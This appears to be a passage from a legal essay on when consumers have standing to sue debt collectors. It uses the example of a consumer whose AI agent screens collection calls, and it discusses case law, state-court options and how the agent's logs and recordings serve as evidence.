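Losing money is usually enough harm for a consumer's claim to proceed. In *Milam v. Selene Finance* (2025), a woman said a false threat of foreclosure led her to pay by a deadline. She then had to borrow for health insurance and pay overdraft fees, and the Seventh Circuit let her claim proceed. The same court accepted a man's claim in *Wood v. Security Credit Services* (2025) because a debt lowers a credit score more when the report doesn't mark it as disputed. In *Thomas v. LVNV Funding* (2025), a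 jury awarded a consumer $250 because a debt buyer took 29 days to report her dispute, but she lost the award on appeal because she had no admissible evidence that the delay harmed her.

Courts disagree more about whether unwanted contact is harmful enough for a consumer to sue. The closest traditional harm is "intrusion upon seclusion", an invasion of privacy. In *Six v. IQ Data International* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a single letter was enough when the consumer had told the collector he had a lawyer. The Seventh Circuit had decided in 2023 that two letters weren't enough.

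The Eighth Circuit sided with the collector in *Denmon v. Kansas Counselors* (2025). The consumer had faxed the collector to dispute the debt and ask for no more contact, and the collector replied with a letter verifying the debt. The majority found no concrete injury, partly because credit reporting law required a response to the dispute. A dissenting judge thought receiving an unwanted letter was intrusive, even if the harm was slight. If Ana wants to dispute the debt and also end contact, her agent should send the two requests in separate messages.

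Suppose the debt buyer calls 28 times in a week about her one debt. Her agent answers every call, so her phone never rings, and she learns of the calls from a summary on Sunday. The buyer has far exceeded Regulation F's limit, but it can argue that it intruded on nobody.

Ana's best answer is *Dickson v. Direct Energy* (2023), in which the Sixth Circuit held that one unwanted voicemail, sent without making the phone ring, was a concrete injury under the TCPA. She could also point out that the law treats a notice as delivered when it reaches a mailbox her agent manages. It would be odd if a validation notice reached Ana through her agent but 28 harassing calls didn't. But delivery rules decide what she is presumed to have received, whereas standing depends on what happened to her. *Dickson* also differs from her case because the plaintiff there had to deal with the message himself.

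Ana might have a stronger claim to standing if she paid for the agent by the minute. At 10 cents a minute and three minutes a call, the 28 calls would cost her $8.40, and federal courts generally accept even small financial losses as injuries. The buyer would reply that she chose to spend the money, and the Supreme Court has said that people can't create standing by paying to protect themselves from a speculative harm. But these calls happened. A flat monthly subscription would be weaker evidence, because she would have paid the same amount without the calls.

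If the agent is free and handles every call without disturbing Ana, she probably can't sue in federal court over the calls alone. She can still sue there over a false statement that leads her to pay, or an error that damages her credit. She may also be able to sue over the calls in state court, because the FDCPA allows suits there and many states don't apply the federal standing test. If the buyer moves the case to federal court and the judge finds no injury, the case normally returns to state court. A state attorney general can act without showing that any particular consumer was distressed.

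### The agent's log as evidence

The agent that shields Ana from the calls can also give her much better evidence of them. People who answer collection calls at work rarely write down the time, and months later they may remember "constant" calls but not how many. Her agent can log every call and keep recordings and the original emails.

The buyer should have records too. Regulation F requires collectors to keep evidence of compliance for three years after their last collection activity on a debt, and any call recordings for three years after the call, but it doesn't require them to record calls. Without Ana's copy, the only account of what the voice agent said might be a line in the buyer's system such as "discussed balance".

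A court would want the recording itself, or an exact copy, and someone who can explain how the software made it. An AI-written summary is much weaker evidence, because the model may have omitted a sentence or invented one. The agent should save the original recording before summarizing it. About a dozen states require everyone on a call to consent to recording, so the agent should announce the recording at the start.

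*Thomas* shows that proof of the violation may not be enough. Ana should also keep evidence of the harm it caused her, such as an overdraft charge, a bill for the agent's time or a message from the hospital about a shift she missed. The log can also hurt her, because she can't hand over only the helpful parts if the buyer demands it in a lawsuit.

An agent also must not provoke violations so that it can record them. In *Sofaly v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* (2025), lawyers wrote dispute letters by hand and filled them with irrelevant details so that the collector would overlook the disputes. They sued when the collector failed to report the debts as disputed, and the Third Circuit upheld sanctions against them. Software could produce thousands of such letters, and a provider that designed it to do this would give courts a reason to distrust every consumer's log.

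Accurate logs would be most useful when combined across customers. One recording of a voice agent giving Ana the wrong deadline might look like an isolated error. If 500 of her provider's customers had recordings of the same mistake and agreed to share them, a state attorney general could identify the collector, the dates and the false statement without waiting for an examination. The provider should remove names, bank details and health information before sharing the recordings.
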